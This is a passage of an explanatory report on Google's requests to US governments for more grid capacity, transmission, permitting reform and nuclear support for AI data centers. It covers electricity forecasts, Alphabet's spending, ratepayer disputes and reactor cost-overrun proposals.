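# Google's energy and data-center advocacy, the US–China AI race, and Google DeepMind's warning about competitive pressure

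## Why does electricity matter to AI companies, and who speaks for Google?

Since 2025 Google has asked US governments for more grid capacity, new long-distance power lines, faster permits and support for nuclear power, and it has tied these requests to American leadership in AI. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the company's AI models, has warned that competition among developers could cause a race to the bottom on safety. Electricity connects the two positions because training or running a large AI model requires a great deal of it.

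Making an AI model and using it both take enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialized chips, which supply computing power known as compute. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, distinguishes training from inference. Training teaches a model by feeding it large datasets, which keeps servers busy for long stretches. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, so its load rises and falls with their demand. The chips give off heat, and cooling them takes more power. Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), says in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that cooling and other overhead in Google's data centers use 9 percent as much power as the computing equipment, compared with an industry average of 54 percent.

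Better chips and software keep cutting the power that each AI task needs. Total use rises anyway. Worldwide data-center demand grew 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, as more people took up AI and heavier uses spread, such as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body.)

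Engineers describe a data center by the power it can draw at any one moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Brandt cites a federal figure of 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year for the average American home, which is an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock uses as much electricity as about 81,000 homes, and one that draws 1 GW uses as much as about 810,000. Majkut (2025) wrote in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* that a large data center in 2025 drew 100 to 200 MW, and that the big AI companies were considering clusters of 1 to 2 GW within a couple of years and 5 GW or more by 2030.

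### Why power can be scarcer than money or chips

Electricity is a small part of what a data center costs. Majkut, who directs the energy program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the chips at roughly 80 percent of the total, the building at 15 percent and electricity at 5 percent. On that split, paying double for electricity raises a developer's total cost by about 5 percent. But a developer who has the chips and the building can't sell any computing until the site is connected to power, even though most of the money has been spent. AI companies will therefore pay a high price to get power soon.

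New data centers often wait years for electricity. According to Majkut, new facilities in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centers, wait up to seven years to connect to the grid. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for five years, so chips bought at the start of a seven-year wait would be due for retirement before they could be switched on. A company can't easily avoid the wait by building its own power plant, either. Manufacturers of gas turbines had filled their order books through 2028 or 2029, and turbine prices had doubled. Transformers, which data centers and power stations both need, took 36 to 48 months to arrive, according to Google's energy policy paper, *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025).

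Electricity looked harder to secure than money, and Majkut calls it the primary bottleneck on AI growth. Majkut and colleagues tested scenarios in which US data-center investment approached $2 trillion through 2030, and judged that American capital markets could finance it if the products proved valuable enough. Many of the plans already included orders for hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they depended on power.

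That claim is somewhat overstated. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the research firm BloombergNEF counted more than 47 GW of US data-center capacity at the end of 2025, 16 percent above its own forecast. The gap between forecast and construction was largest in Texas, which fits Majkut's observation that developers were moving to places with quicker permits. Others plan to avoid the wait altogether. A study by the research firm Cleanview, reported in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, found that a third of planned data centers would sit "behind the meter", with their own power supply on site, mostly from gas. So far the shortage has changed where companies build, what fuel they burn and how much they pay, but it has not stopped the construction of data centers or of the power supply and grid connections they need.

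### From power plant to data center, and who decides

A power plant generates electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local equipment delivers it to the customer. No single authority governs this whole path. Both the plant and any very large customer need an interconnection, which is the permission and equipment to join the grid.

A power plant's regulator depends on its fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and rules on requests to restart them, extend their lives or raise their output. Gas, solar and wind projects deal mainly with state and local authorities. Any project that needs a federal approval may also need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The fullest review, an environmental impact statement, takes three years on average and runs to more than 1,200 pages, according to Porat and colleagues. Opponents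 often sue before construction begins.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission lines and wholesale power sales. It sets the rules for how grid planners prepare for future needs and divide costs. An order it finalized in 2024 requires them to plan 20 years ahead and update the plan every five years. But FERC does not approve the route of most new lines. The builder of a line across several states needs rights of way from landowners and approval from each state's public utility commission, and states often disagree about who benefits and therefore who should pay. Porat and colleagues say that planning and permitting one large line can take a decade or more.

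State commissions also set the rates that utilities charge their customers. In most states, a utility earns a fixed return on each dollar it invests. Google argues in its paper that this rewards utilities more for new construction than for getting more out of existing wires.

Grid operators run the system from hour to hour. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and had about 16 GW of data-center demand at the end of 2025. Before a new power plant can connect, the operator studies what upgrades the grid would need. A data center usually applies through its local utility and asks for the most power it could ever need, plus a margin. Arrangements vary by region. The main Texas grid is largely outside FERC's authority, and the West has 38 separate "balancing authorities" that mostly plan and operate on their own.

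Permitting means the reviews and approvals a project needs before construction. Many different bodies handle these steps, so Google takes its requests to Congress, federal agencies and the states at once. Google wants the steps shortened, and Porat and colleagues describe them as obstacles. The steps also give landowners, neighbors and electricity customers their chance to object.

### How much electricity US data centers use, and may use

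American electricity demand barely grew for two decades. In 2025 it rose 2 percent, and data centers contributed around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 192 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2024, which was 4.7 percent of the country's electricity.

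The forecasts for 2030 agree on steep growth but little else. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, published a range in *Powering Intelligence*, a 2026 study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues. BloombergNEF published two figures based on different methods.

| Forecast | What the forecasters count | US data centers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab (Smith and colleagues) | Expected shipments of servers and chips | 649 TWh, 11.8% of US electricity (range 521–843 TWh) |
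| EPRI (Blanford and colleagues) | Sites in operation, under construction and planned | About 380–790 TWh, 9–17% of US electricity |
| BloombergNEF, base case (Utility Dive) | Projects likely to go ahead | 118 GW |
| BloombergNEF, alternative (Utility Dive) | Expected deliveries of AI chips | About 160 GW |

S&P Global's estimate is higher still, at more than 180 GW. BloombergNEF finds that outside forecasts differ by up to about 100 GW, more than twice what existed at the end of 2025.

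Part of the disagreement is only about units. Gigawatts measure how much power a site can draw, and terawatt-hours measure how much energy it uses over a year. The Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of about 74 GW, which is compatible with 118 GW of capacity if data centers run well below their maximum. They appear to do so now. Their 192 TWh in 2024 is an average of 22 GW, while EPRI counts 35 to 44 GW of computing capacity for that year. The comparison with households is therefore an upper limit. A 1 GW site would often use less electricity than 810,000 homes, although one that trains models day and night would come closer.

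The rest of the disagreement is real. The most important assumption in the Berkeley Lab's model is how heavily companies use inference servers. Smith and colleagues' central case has these servers running at 20 percent of their computing capability in 2030 and drawing 20 percent of rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent lifts the national total from 649 to 782 TWh. The total falls to 590 TWh if AI chips last four years instead of five, and to 578 TWh if companies install 15 percent fewer of them in the United States. Smith and colleagues widened their range because reliable data on how long chips last and how intensively companies use them for training are scarce.

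Forecasters who count projects have a different problem, since developers announce more than they build. BloombergNEF added about 100 GW of proposed capacity to its list in one year, and the list now includes more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt. Blanford and colleagues advise treating announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, and their range depends on how much of it developers finish. They also count cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley Lab leaves out.

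Most revisions have been upward. EPRI's projections are about 60 percent above those it made in 2024, and BloombergNEF raised its 2030 base case by 52 percent within months. But the Berkeley Lab slightly lowered its figures for past years, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data suggested.

The Berkeley Lab study bears on Google's case for a bigger grid in two ways. Smith and colleagues do not model shortages of grid power, so their 649 TWh is what the expected machines would use if enough electricity were available. They also calculate that data centers would account for 33 percent of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030, assuming the national forecast from the body that monitors grid reliability is right. Factories, vehicles and everything else would account for the rest, so the country would need to expand its grid even without an AI boom.

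### Google's electricity and its spending

Google's data centers used 42 TWh worldwide in 2025, 38.4 percent more than in 2024 and more than double the 2022 figure, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). That is an average draw of nearly 5 GW. Offices and other sites brought the company's total to 43.6 TWh, about as much as New Zealand consumes, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The total has grown roughly 3.5-fold since 2019, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption by all the world's data centers at 485 TWh in 2025, which makes Google's share close to 9 percent.

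Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised its spending plans repeatedly. In February 2026 it forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. By July the forecast had risen to $195 billion to $205 billion, with about 60 percent for servers and the rest for data centers and networking equipment, and management expected a further increase in 2027 (S&P Global, 2026). *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives quarterly figures that add up to about $132 billion for the first nine months, compared with roughly $91 billion for all of 2025. Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan.

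Delay is expensive at this scale because about 60 percent of the 2026 plan, or $120 billion, is for servers, which earn nothing until they have power. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and the company issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Its ability to raise $41 billion in three months shows that it is not short of funds, but it no longer pays for the buildout out of current earnings.

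Google has started looking for ways to get electricity without relying on the grid. In the first half of 2026 it finished buying Intersect Power's data-center and energy business for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt, which gives it a pipeline of sites where power can be generated next to the servers. But on-site generation supplied only 0.05 percent of Google's electricity in 2025, so for now the company depends on the public grid and the regulators who govern it.

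### One company, two voices

The people who put Google's case to those regulators don't build its models. Four executives wrote the 2025 energy paper for legislators and officials: Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer; Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business; James Manyika, a senior vice president whose job covers research and society; and Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. Most of the statements this comparison treats as Google's come from the company's global affairs team and energy staff.

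Google DeepMind, led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, develops the Gemini models and publishes research on how advanced AI could go wrong. Its warning about a race to the bottom concerns competitive pressure, the incentive to cut safety effort or move faster because a rival may get ahead.

Google DeepMind still has a stake in the buildout, and Google's policy staff ask for electricity in large part on its behalf. Alphabet's first capital spending forecast for 2026 centered on more compute for Google DeepMind and on demand from cloud customers, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Projects 2026 Capex Surge after Strong Quarterly Results*. A project with PJM to connect new power plants faster also uses Google DeepMind's tools.

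It is unclear whether Google's energy requests ease or add to the competitive pressure that its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, warns about. More electricity might reassure a developer that fears falling behind because it lacks power, but it might equally let every developer move faster at once.

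## What has Google asked for on the grid, transmission and permitting?

Energy comes first among the recommendations in Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent to the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting advice for a national AI plan. In a two-paragraph passage, Google argued that a possible lack of new energy supply was the core near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. The compute needed to train AI models had been doubling every six months, and the power demand of AI data centers would grow by nearly 40 GW worldwide between 2024 and 2026, according to one forecast. Google asked for transmission and permitting reform, government help with the financial risk of new kinds of power plant, better grid planning, closer links between regional grids and more training for the building trades, but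 it did not name an energy bill or a sum of money.

Google made its detailed requests on April 30, when it announced the energy paper by Porat and colleagues. Eight of the paper's fifteen proposals concern the grid, environmental review and data centers that can cut their power demand. The other seven concern power plants and the electrical workforce.

By January 2026, Google's main concern had shifted from power supply to transmission. One of its energy executives said that connecting to the transmission system had become the biggest problem in powering data centers from the grid, with waits of more than a decade in some parts of the country, according to Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* (2026). This matters for policy because a new power plant doesn't help a data center if the transmission line between them is full.

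### More power through existing lines

A power line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so its operator limits the current, often by assuming hot, still weather. Sensors that measure the actual wind and temperature let the operator send more power on a cool or breezy day. Other devices shift power from full lines to emptier ones. Porat and colleagues want state legislatures and Congress to make utilities consider these "grid-enhancing technologies" whenever they plan, and cite studies that estimate a possible gain of up to 100 GW of transmission capacity. That gain would be spread across the country in small amounts, not necessarily where anyone wants to build a data center.

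Utilities earn a fixed return on their spending, which gives them a reason to ignore cheap equipment. Suppose $2 million of sensors would save customers $10 million a year in congestion costs, the extra they pay when a full line keeps cheaper power from reaching them. At a 10 percent return, the sensors would earn the utility $200,000 a year, while a $200 million new line would earn it $20 million. Porat and colleagues propose "shared savings," in which regulators would let the utility keep part of what customers save. A quarter of the savings in this example would be $2.5 million a year. The new line would still earn more, so shared savings would reduce the utility's bias toward expensive projects but not remove it.

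States make most of these decisions. Colorado, California and Virginia had already adopted new approaches when Google's paper appeared, and FERC's 2024 planning order requires grid planners to consider several of the technologies. Google has also joined with the manufacturer CTC Global to spread advanced conductors, replacement wires that can double a line's capacity. Corio (2026), Google's head of data center energy, describes this work in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

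### New lines across state borders

Porat and colleagues recommend the transmission provisions of the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024, which dealt with disputes over the routes and costs of interstate lines. If a line carries power from Wyoming to Nevada across Utah, for example, Utah gets the towers but perhaps little of the power, so its commission has reason to refuse the route, or at least to refuse to pay. Under the bill, planners would have used a standard method to divide a line's cost among regions in proportion to what each gained from it. The bill would also have made it easier for FERC to approve large lines in the national interest when a state had blocked a route or left it undecided. FERC already has this "backstop" authority, but only inside corridors that the Department of Energy has designated.

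That bill lapsed with the Congress that drafted it, four months before Google recommended its provisions. At a House hearing in May 2026, Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, again called for streamlined backstop authority with safeguards for customers and states, S&P Global reported. Clark (2026), who put the state regulators' case at the same hearing, said that states generally support planning across regions and would accept faster federal reviews, but warned that federal transmission planning would raise rates if it supplanted the states' own work or contradicted their energy policies. The disagreement is more about who can be made to host and pay for new lines than about whether the country needs them.

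Google also asked Congress to write into law the main features of Order 1920, FERC's 20-year planning order of 2024. For years, utilities planned around local reliability, which made sense while demand was flat. The order makes them build scenarios from seven specified factors, such as expected changes in demand and in the mix of power plants. Porat and colleagues want legislation because a later commission could weaken the order or a court could strike it down. Some state commissions were still litigating the extent of FERC's authority over planning in May 2026, according to Clark.

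Google also asked western legislatures to opt in to regional electricity markets and FERC to keep approving the market designs. The West has 38 balancing authorities, and each keeps enough capacity for its own busiest hour even though those hours don't coincide. Cheap power in one area may also go unused while a neighbor runs an expensive plant. In a regional market, a single operator would choose the cheapest plants across the whole area. California passed a law in September 2025 that lets its grid operator take part in a market under independent regional governance. But the two designs FERC had approved come from competing operators, so the West may end up with two separate markets.

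### Environmental reviews and transformers

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), opponents of a project can sue over an inadequate environmental review, though the law does not forbid harmful projects. Porat and colleagues ask Congress to let more energy projects, such as geothermal wells, advanced reactors and carbon capture, qualify for a categorical exclusion, which lets an agency skip the long review for a type of project that it expects to have no significant effect. They also ask Congress to change the rules for lawsuits over energy projects, which can delay a project after the agency has approved it.

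Representative Rich McCormick, the Georgia Republican who chaired a House hearing on the subject in February 2026, said reviews averaged 26 months and lawsuits could add up to six years, even though agencies win roughly three-quarters of them, according to IANS's *AI's power race hits US permit wall* (2026). By those figures agencies lose about one case in four, so faster approval without an effective right to sue would let some defective reviews stand, though supporters of reform see the lawsuits as needless delay. The Supreme Court had already made such suits harder to win in May 2025, when it told lower courts to defer to agencies on how far a review must reach.

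Despite long waits for delivery, the few companies that make large transformers hesitate to build new factories that take many years to pay off. Porat and colleagues want Congress to renew the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance production it considers vital, and then appropriate money for transformer factories. This is one of the few grid requests that would directly cost the federal government money. Google did not repeat it on the energy page of its June 2026 white paper, although that page linked to the 2025 paper as Google's full energy agenda.

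### Data centers that cut their demand

Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, usually on a few very hot or very cold days, so much of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the year. A data center that can use less power in those hours, a practice called demand response, needs fewer new plants and wires, and a utility can connect it sooner. In a January 2026 letter to Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, Google (2026) said it can postpone some computing tasks or move them to another data center. The company has also agreed to pause data centers in two states when their grids are overloaded, according to ITPro's *Google: we need more energy for AI*.

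In the 2025 paper, Google asked FERC to work with grid operators and utilities on ways to reward this flexibility, and asked Congress to give FERC clear instructions. Existing programs developed for other kinds of customers, and Porat and colleagues say the rules will have to adapt to how AI data centers use power. They also want participation to be voluntary. Texas made it mandatory in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which lets the grid operator have new loads of 75 MW or more cut off during an emergency.

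Cost limits how flexible data centers are likely to be about when they use power. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so pausing the machines saves very little and leaves expensive chips idle. A lower power bill would seldom justify that, but getting connected to the grid years earlier could. This is why Google's request about demand response is also a request about interconnection.

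### What the administration and FERC took up

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommended keeping existing power plants open, using better grid technology and upgraded lines to move more power along existing routes, and finding ways for large customers to manage their power use at critical times. It also favored faster grid connections for power plants that can run on demand. Google had asked for much of this. But the plan didn't propose a way to divide the cost of interstate transmission lines or new federal authority over their routes, both of which would require Congress to act.

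President Trump signed an order on data-center permitting the same day. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the lines, substations and gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal equipment that serve them. It does not list wind or solar equipment. Agencies were to find or create categorical exclusions for these projects, speed up their permits and offer federal land as sites. Google had asked in its paper for exclusions for energy sources, and Trump extended the idea to the data centers themselves.

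The order's reach is limited because most data centers stand on private land, and NEPA applies only where a project needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money. Davidson (2026) pointed out in *House Science Committee takes on data center permitting* that data center permitting is largely outside the federal government's control. The order can help a project that is on federal property or fills wetlands, but it can't change a county zoning board's decision or shorten the wait for a utility connection.

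FERC's work on large loads bears more directly on that queue. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent the commission a proposal for national rules on connecting customers of more than 20 MW to the transmission system, and asked for final action by the end of April 2026. These customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require. Those willing to cut their demand on request or bring their own generation would have their connection requests studied faster. States have traditionally controlled how retail customers connect to the grid, so any federal rule of this kind invites a legal challenge.

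In December 2025 FERC also ordered PJM to write clearer rules for large customers located beside power plants. PJM had to offer them new kinds of transmission service, including some for customers that can limit how much power they take from the grid. This is close to what Google wanted, which was to let data centers connect earlier if they accept a less certain supply.

### The February 2026 hearing and the permitting bills

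Marsden Hanna, who heads Google's energy and sustainability policy, testified before a House Science subcommittee on February 24, 2026. Hanna said utilities were telling Google that connecting a new facility could take five years, sometimes ten, and tied Google's requests to winning the AI race (reported by IANS). Hanna asked Congress for less permitting bureaucracy, a workable federal process for approving transmission lines, and certainty for new energy projects. That list comes from Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee presses for faster transmission and permitting* (2026), an automated summary that misspells Hanna's name, but Google asked for nearly the same things in its June white paper.

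Another witness, Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted broader deregulation, including privately financed utilities that would serve large customers without connecting to the public grid. In written testimony, Lambermont (2026) cited a Department of Energy report in which 104 GW of firm power retires by 2030 while demand grows by 35 to 108 GW. If those figures are right, planned closures could create as large a gap in supply as all new demand, and Congress could narrow it by keeping old plants running as well as by approving new ones.

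Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, testified that very few operators disclose how much energy and water each data center uses, and that no other major US sector had as many gaps in its public data. Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Data Center Permitting* that communities should not have to decide whether to accept a data center without basic facts about its electricity and water use, noise and effect on prices. Google's requests would speed up those decisions, but they do not include a general disclosure requirement.

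The main permitting bill in Congress was the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025. It would narrow NEPA reviews and restrict lawsuits over them. That covers one of Google's requests, but the bill has no plan for another, siting interstate transmission lines and dividing their cost. Senate negotiators worked on a wider package. S&P Global reported that by May 2026 members of both parties accepted that a deal would need changes to NEPA, limits on states' power to block gas pipelines, and measures to expand transmission. They expected a bill by early summer.

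A dispute over offshore wind was an obstacle to permitting reform. The Trump administration had moved against offshore projects, and an exception in the House bill let it continue. Senators Martin Heinrich, Sheldon Whitehouse and Brian Schatz, the Democrats most active on permitting reform, said their support depended on curbing those actions, Heatmap reported. Google's third request to Congress relates to the same dispute. Faster reviews don't protect developers from the risk that an administration will revoke or freeze their permits. Protection against that risk is usually called "permitting certainty".

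Google was still asking for the permitting law in June 2026. One page of its white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which is mostly about regulating AI, calls for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the grid. The proposal is more modest than President Eisenhower's program, begun in 1956, in which the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstate highways out of fuel taxes. Google suggests a public-private initiative and a permitting law, but names no budget, tax or federal builder. Any permitting bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

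### What Google offers in return

Hanna told the subcommittee that "we pay our way", meaning that Google pays for all the electricity its data centers use and for the additional grid equipment they need, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026). Google does this mainly through a type of contract it calls the Capacity Commitment Framework, which it first used in early 2025.

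A utility takes a large risk when it builds a substation and a power plant for one data center. If the developer cancels, or uses half the power it asked for, other customers may have to cover the remaining cost for decades. Under the framework, the customer signs a binding commitment before construction, so the utility can invest knowing that someone will pay. Several utilities had adopted it by November 2025, according to Google's letter to the three senators. Nevada was the first to approve a companion arrangement, the Clean Transition Tariff, under which Google pays for both the new clean power it selects and ordinary utility service, so that other customers don't bear the extra cost of Google's preferences.

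Regulators have been moving the same way. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, count at least 38 special tariffs for large loads since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Typical terms are minimum monthly payments, exit fees and contracts of more than ten years. But in December 2024 Google called a separate rate class for data centers "discriminatory", as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out. A rate class can impose much the same costs as a contract that Google negotiates for itself, but a state commission sets the terms for everyone in the class.

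In his State of the Union address on the evening of Hanna's testimony, Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" under which technology companies would provide for their own power needs. Google signed on March 4. According to Corio, the company promised to pay for all its power and for any infrastructure its growth directly requires, bring new energy to the grid, strengthen local supply, create jobs and keep improving efficiency. The pledge is voluntary, but in its June paper Google supported writing the provisions into federal law, which would hold its competitors to the same terms.

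Google's household comparisons for its contribution to electricity supply are inconsistent. In March, Corio said Google had added more than 22 GW to the world's grids, and compared this with the use of 4.7 million American homes. The June white paper lists nearly 35 GW under contract, "enough new capacity" for over 28 million homes. The capacity figure rose by about 60 percent, but the number of homes rose sixfold. If an average household draws 1.2 kilowatts, the June comparison works only if every plant runs at nearly full output all year. The March comparison implies about a quarter of full output, which is realistic for a portfolio made up mostly of wind and solar. Both totals are worldwide, so neither shows how much Google has added to the American grid.

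### Whether data centers lower other customers' bills

Google claims that it does more than pay its share. In the body of the June white paper, it says that data-center growth "can actually reduce electricity rates". In the summary, it presents this possibility as an expected result, describing large AI data centers as "ultimately lowering residential electric rates".

If a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, those costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a new data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours. If the utility already has spare equipment, the average falls to 9.1 cents and everyone gains. If it has to add equipment costing $200 million a year and spreads the cost over all customers, the average rises to 10.9 cents. Contracts like Google's are meant to make the data center pay that $200 million.

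As evidence, Google links to the study by Beer and colleagues of the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own. Beer and colleagues reviewed eleven quantitative studies, interviewed four experts and analyzed prices in PJM. They found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. An earlier E3 study for a legislative commission in Virginia reached the same conclusion. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that the sites each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve.

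EPRI found that data-center growth between 2015 and 2024 modestly reduced average US electricity rates compared with what they would otherwise have been, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases* (2026). This finding independently supports Google's claim that data-center growth can lower rates.

The comparison of states doesn't establish that data centers keep rates down. Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases, while demand fell and rates rose most in California and New York. But developers look for places with cheap power and room on the grid, so low prices may have attracted the data centers. California has also spent heavily on preventing wildfires, which may explain some of its rate increase. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies rest on correlation, and they cite a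 Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county's first data center opened.

The evidence least favorable to Google concerns PJM and comes from the study that Google cites. PJM holds an auction in which power plant owners sell commitments to be available at peak demand, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to growing demand, primarily from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements, changes in the market's design and other supply-side causes. They also report that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of state rates found the same general pattern except in the PJM region. That is a large exception, since PJM had roughly a third of the country's data-center load at the end of 2025.

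Both findings can be true because a data center can raise prices without being subsidized. Even if it pays the whole cost of its substation, lines and electricity, it competes with other customers for a limited supply of power, which can raise the price for everyone. Beer and colleagues compare this to a housing market where demand outpaces construction. They expect the effect to fade as new supply arrives, but how long that takes depends on permits and interconnection. A company's promise to pay for its own infrastructure doesn't address the price increase, but a promise to bring new power does, provided the power arrives in the same region, at the hours when it is needed and no later than the data center.

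The historical evidence is also weaker because the period that EPRI studied ended before the higher PJM auction price took effect in June 2025. Wholesale power costs in PJM then rose 76 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Energy Central noted, although data centers were only one cause. The E3 study is therefore consistent with rates falling where there is spare capacity and rising where supply is tight. It does not support the headline *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity Costs* (2026), which its sponsor, the Data Center Coalition, gave it.

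Outsiders can't easily check what Google itself pays. Some of its data centers buy power under public tariffs, but others have individual agreements. Google told the senators that the pricing in those agreements is confidential, although regulators can review it. The senators replied that all energy users pay for the upgrades that connect data centers to the grid, and that the companies had given little detail about how they would cover their full share. E3's Virginia study is evidence against the first claim as a general statement, but the complaint about missing detail is fair because the contracts that would settle the matter are private.

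### Local opposition, and who would gain

The dispute over electricity bills has weakened support for the industry in the places where it wants to build. By February 2026 legislators in New York had proposed a three-year moratorium on data centers, and communities around the Great Lakes were adopting their own moratoria, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). Ohio lawmakers had introduced a broad set of bills regulating the industry. Representative Emilia Sykes of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Hanna, wanted protections in place before construction. Lofgren warned companies that public acceptance was fragile and that a rush to build would provoke a backlash.

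None of Google's federal requests would override a local moratorium. Google responds to local opposition with offers to communities. Corio lists money for schools and home weatherizing, training for electricians, and, by Google's own estimate, nine further jobs in the local economy for each job at a data center. Google told the senators that many local governments offer reduced property taxes for a set period, which "paying our way" on electricity doesn't account for.

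At a House hearing in April 2026, members of both parties agreed that data centers should pay, but disagreed about whether the states could enforce this alone or needed a stronger federal role, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition's *House EC Energy Sub Hearing on AI and the Grid* (2026).

Most of what Google wants would help any large user of electricity. A steel mill, a car factory or a wind farm waiting to connect would gain as much from long-range planning, a western electricity market, shorter reviews or an extra transformer factory. The Electricity Customer Alliance, whose members include Google and Microsoft, has asked the House for faster construction of transmission and generation for large customers in general, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on AI and Energy Resources*. Demand-response rules designed for AI computing would benefit a narrower group, and Trump's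 permitting order benefits a narrower one still. The Capacity Commitment Framework is open to any large customer in principle, but it suits companies that can commit to years of payments before a site earns anything. Google can do that more easily than a small AI developer or a manufacturer with uncertain orders.

Rules that treat everyone alike can still benefit AI companies first. When customers compete for capacity from a new line or power plant, a data-center developer can usually outbid a factory for which power is a major expense.

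## What has Google asked for on nuclear power and other firm generation?

Google's other energy requests are meant to increase the electricity supply. Most concern firm power, generation that can run at any hour, such as nuclear, geothermal or gas.

A data center needs electricity day and night. For one that uses 900 MW on average, wind and solar farms that average a quarter of their full output would need 3.6 GW of capacity to produce enough electricity over a year, and the site would still need batteries or other plants on calm nights. A single 1 GW reactor running 90 percent of the time produces the same amount, with gaps mainly for refueling. Gas plants can also run around the clock, but turbines are scarce and the plants emit carbon dioxide, so in its 2025 energy paper Google asks for help with gas only where the plant captures its carbon.

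### Why utilities avoid going first

The last two reactors that an American utility built from scratch, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than twice their original estimate and started about seven years late. S&P Global (2024) reported that after Southern Company finished them in 2024, other utilities wanted more federal support before building their own, above all "insurance" against cost overruns. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, says cost overruns and delays have held back both traditional and newer reactor designs.

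The first buyer of a design pays for mistakes that later buyers avoid. If the first reactor costs $10 billion and the fifth costs $6 billion, every utility would rather buy the fifth, but there won't be a fifth if they all wait.

A long-term contract with Google guarantees the plant's owner a customer for about 20 years, which makes banks more willing to lend. But someone still has to pay if construction costs double, and Google wants the federal government to take on some of that risk.

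### Federal cover for cost overruns

Porat and colleagues asked Congress either to expand the powers of the Energy Department's loan office or to create a separate way to cover cost overruns on advanced reactors. A federal loan lowers the interest a builder pays, but the builder still owes more if the project goes over budget. Overrun coverage would pay part of that excess.

The bill closest to the second idea is the US Senate's *Accelerating Reliable Capacity Act of 2026*, or ARC Act, which Senators Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in February. To qualify, a builder would need a federally guaranteed loan and a detailed cost estimate approved by the Energy Secretary. The builder would pay all costs up to 120 percent of that estimate. The government could then cover up to half of any further costs, to a maximum of 30 percent of the estimate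 or $1.2 billion, whichever is less.

Suppose a reactor estimated at $5 billion ends up costing $8 billion. The builder pays the first $1 billion of the overrun and the government can pay half of the remaining $2 billion, so the builder bears $2 billion of the $3 billion overrun. If two large reactors estimated at $15 billion cost $30 billion, as a repeat of Vogtle might, the cap limits federal help to $1.2 billion, or 8 percent of the overrun. The cover would therefore help with small reactors but do little for a large project that ran far over its estimate.

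The government would pay only once the plant was in service, and only if the loan was not in default. These conditions give companies a reason to finish, but a builder that gave up halfway, which may be the outcome utilities fear most, would get nothing from the program. Taxpayers could still lose money on the guaranteed loan in that case.

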